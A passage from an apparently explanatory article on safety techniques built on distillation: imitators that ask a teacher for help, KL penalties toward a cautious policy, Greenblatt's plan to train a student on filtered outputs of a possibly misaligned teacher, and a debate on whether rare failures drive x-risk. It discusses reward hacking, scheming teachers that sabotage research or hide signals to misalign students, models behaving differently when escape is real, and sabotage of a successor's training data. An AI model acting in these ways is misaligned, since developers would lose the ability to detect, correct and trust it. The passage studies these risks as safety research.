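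The true policy drops out of the set only if its weight falls below $\alpha$, and the teacher's own actions rarely lower it that far. If its prior weight is $w$, the probability that it ever drops out is at most $\alpha/w$, which is 1% when $w=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.0001$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the student safer, but it also keeps more candidates in the set, so the student asks more often.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the student asks for help less and less over time, and tested this in a simulated travel agency. An employee picks restaurants for three clients by making four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client quits after becoming confident that the choices no longer follow the right pattern. The student had about half a million candidate models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which brought a request, it asked for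 help 487 times on average, or on about 4% of requests, and no client quit in 20 runs.

The proven guarantee is much weaker than the experimental result. The proofs give an upper limit on the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. For the travel agency, that limit is about $2\times10^{50}$ if all candidates start with equal weight, while the actual sum averaged at most about 487.

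Harm that the teacher causes only rarely is also harder to rule out than harm it never causes. In the yellow-light example, suppose the true driver is the cautious one. Counting the times when the student asks, the car drives on 10% + 40% × 10% = 14% of the time instead of 10%. The probability of an action can at most double at any one step, but the increases can build up over many uncertain steps. Cohen and colleagues' theorem for rare events is very loose. With two actions and the weights above, it is informative only if the teacher's probability of causing the event is below roughly $10^{-73{,}000}$.

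They consider it a main weakness that the true teacher must be among the candidates, because a computational model of a person will never be exact. If every candidate is wrong in the same way, they can all predict the same harmful action, and the student will take it without asking.

Distillation is not an exception in practice, even though a list of all networks of the teacher's design would include the teacher. With equal prior weights on the $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ networks counted earlier, $w$ is minute, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. The student would then have to consider nearly every network that roughly fits the data, so it would almost always query the teacher. A student smaller than its teacher may also be unable to represent the teacher at all.

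Cohen and colleagues describe several robot experiments with versions that need less computation. In these, the student queries the teacher when a separate program predicts a large error, or when a small group of trained networks disagree. These students needed fewer labels and took fewer risks. However, a few networks trained on the same recordings can all learn the same shortcut. If every network brakes only when the dashboard light is on, none will brake for a pedestrian when the light is off, and the student won't query the teacher because the networks don't disagree.

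A cautious imitator could also help when a developer wants to improve the derived model by reinforcement learning. Developers often penalize the new policy for moving away from a trusted one, using the KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes using the cautious imitator as the trusted policy. Its probability $p(a\mid s)$ is never above the teacher's as long as the true teacher is in the set, so

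$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}\;\ge\;\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(a\mid s)} ,$$

and the penalty is at least as strong as if the developer had used the teacher itself. An ordinary imitator can overestimate the probability of a bad action and so let the new policy take it cheaply. According to the same work, this is the only imitator that asks for help for which anyone has proved such an inequality.

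Every version of asking for help needs someone available to answer. That may be practical for a travel agency, but a developer who distills a model to save money would have to keep the expensive teacher running. The method is also only as safe as the helper. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a similar arrangement for settings where mistakes can't be undone, and its agent also tries to follow a mentor's policy.

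### Copying the skills of a teacher nobody trusts

Sometimes a developer wants a student that does not behave like its teacher everywhere. In *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt proposed using the work of a powerful teacher that may be seriously misaligned to train a weaker model that probably isn't. The student would usually be about as large as the teacher and should end up with nearly all of its skills. In his main case, the teacher gained its skills through reinforcement learning, and the student is the model from before that training.

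Distillation gives the developer more choice over what to train on than the original training did. To make the teacher capable, the developer may have had to use whatever tasks taught it the most, including tasks on which it learned bad habits. The trained teacher can then demonstrate its skills on almost any set of prompts, so the developer can pick prompts on which it behaves well and discard examples that still look bad.

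Greenblatt's example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Suppose the teacher did this often during reinforcement learning, and this led to *scheming*, where a model hides its real aims from its developers. A little extra training might stop the reward hacking on one set of prompts without removing the scheming. The developer would then run the teacher on those prompts, filter the results and train the student on the filtered results. If the scheming arose only because reward hacking had earned high scores, the student might never develop it.

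The developer couldn't simply have filtered the original training in the same way. The teacher also learned useful skills from many of the runs with reward hacking, and reinforcement learning would have pushed it to find hacks that the filter missed. Distillation doesn't reward the teacher for getting past the filter, so a less reliable filter may be enough.

The two-weight model from earlier, with output $a+bf$, shows how this could work and how it could fail. Let $a$ stand for a skill and $b$ for a fault that shows only when $f$ is large. The teacher has $a=1$ and $b=1$, and the student starts with both at 0. If the student trains only on prompts with $f=0$, it learns $a=1$ and keeps $b=0$, so it gains the skill without the fault. But suppose some training prompts have $f=0.1$. The teacher's output on these is 1.1, close enough to 1 to pass a filter. To fit both kinds of prompt exactly,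 the student must learn $a=1$ and $b=1$, which gives it the teacher's whole fault along with the skill.

Greenblatt raised the same concern about real models. Even if no example contains anything bad, the exact pattern of the teacher's answers carries information about the teacher. Training on those answers might therefore recreate an internal structure much like the teacher's, with the same safety problems.

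He gave other reasons why the plan might fail. Some bad examples may be too subtle to notice. If the student has to learn alignment research, its examples must include research that the teacher could have sabotaged. A scheming teacher might also hide signals in its work that make the student misaligned. Even with good examples, distillation could produce another schemer if training a sufficiently capable model to look good tends to produce one. He thought this might be basically hopeless to prevent.

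To detect subtle sabotage, he suggested questioning the student during training. A student has to understand the sabotage to learn to imitate it, and there may be a period when it understands it but is not yet misaligned enough to lie. Training on the most suspicious examples last would make that period easier to find.

He also hoped, more speculatively, that the student would become a mixture of possible agents that all act like the teacher on the chosen prompts but differ elsewhere. Some of them might misbehave clumsily enough for the developer to notice, so the mixture would be safer than a single agent with a consistent plan. A bad teacher's plan would then be hard to pass on because of the same ambiguity that affects a good teacher's behavior. But he acknowledged that the student might instead accurately predict the teacher's behavior on new prompts, including its rare failures.

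The experiments on inherited traits give some support to both Greenblatt's hope and his doubts. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, student models trained on mathematics problems inherited less misbehavior than those trained on broad prompts, but they still inherited some. In the Gemini experiments, replacing the answers behind a trait worked better than leaving them out, which supports his idea of first training the teacher to behave well on the chosen prompts.

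A student with new random weights would not share the teacher's starting point, but it would have to relearn everything from pretraining. Greenblatt expected this to cost less than the original pretraining, though he wasn't sure how much less. He called techniques of this kind mildly to moderately promising. Much of their appeal is their low cost, which lets a developer try many versions if they have some way to tell whether the techniques are working.

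### Are rare failures the main danger?

Whether it is good enough for a derived model to behave well on nearly every prompt depends on how much damage it can do on the rest. AI safety researchers disagreed about this in a November 2026 discussion, published in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026). "X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.

RohanS was about 90% confident that current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs they meet in practice. If they do, he thought there was about an 80% chance that this would remain true up to the first superintelligent systems. He also believed that even if people only ever built systems like these, misalignment would pose an existential risk of more than 10% because of what the systems would do on the few remaining inputs.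 He thought there was about a 20% chance he would change his mind on this within six months.

Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with that last claim. He thought most of the risk came from AI systems that consistently have large-scale goals nobody intended. But he accepted that systems with such goals only on rare occasions could make that outcome significantly more likely. He guessed, without much confidence, that they would not more than double the risk. Doubling is a natural threshold because preventing failures that more than double the risk would remove more than half of it.

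Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked whether the claim about current AI systems would also be true of human slaves. People can follow almost every order while wanting something very different, so good behavior on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about what someone would do with a real chance to act otherwise.

Carlsmith (2025) is more optimistic in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, arguing that an AI system with motivations quite unlike a person's can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". This standard is easier to meet than good behavior on every input, and a developer could focus training and tests on the highest-stakes cases.

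Those are often the hardest cases to put in the data. A developer can't safely give a model a real opportunity to escape control to record what it does, so the training examples have to be simulations. A student may behave differently when the opportunity is real.

One of the two kinds of danger in the debate can also lead to the other. Suppose a model misbehaves in only one of a million rollouts, but in that one it sabotages the training data it is preparing for its successor. If nobody notices, the successor could misbehave all the time.
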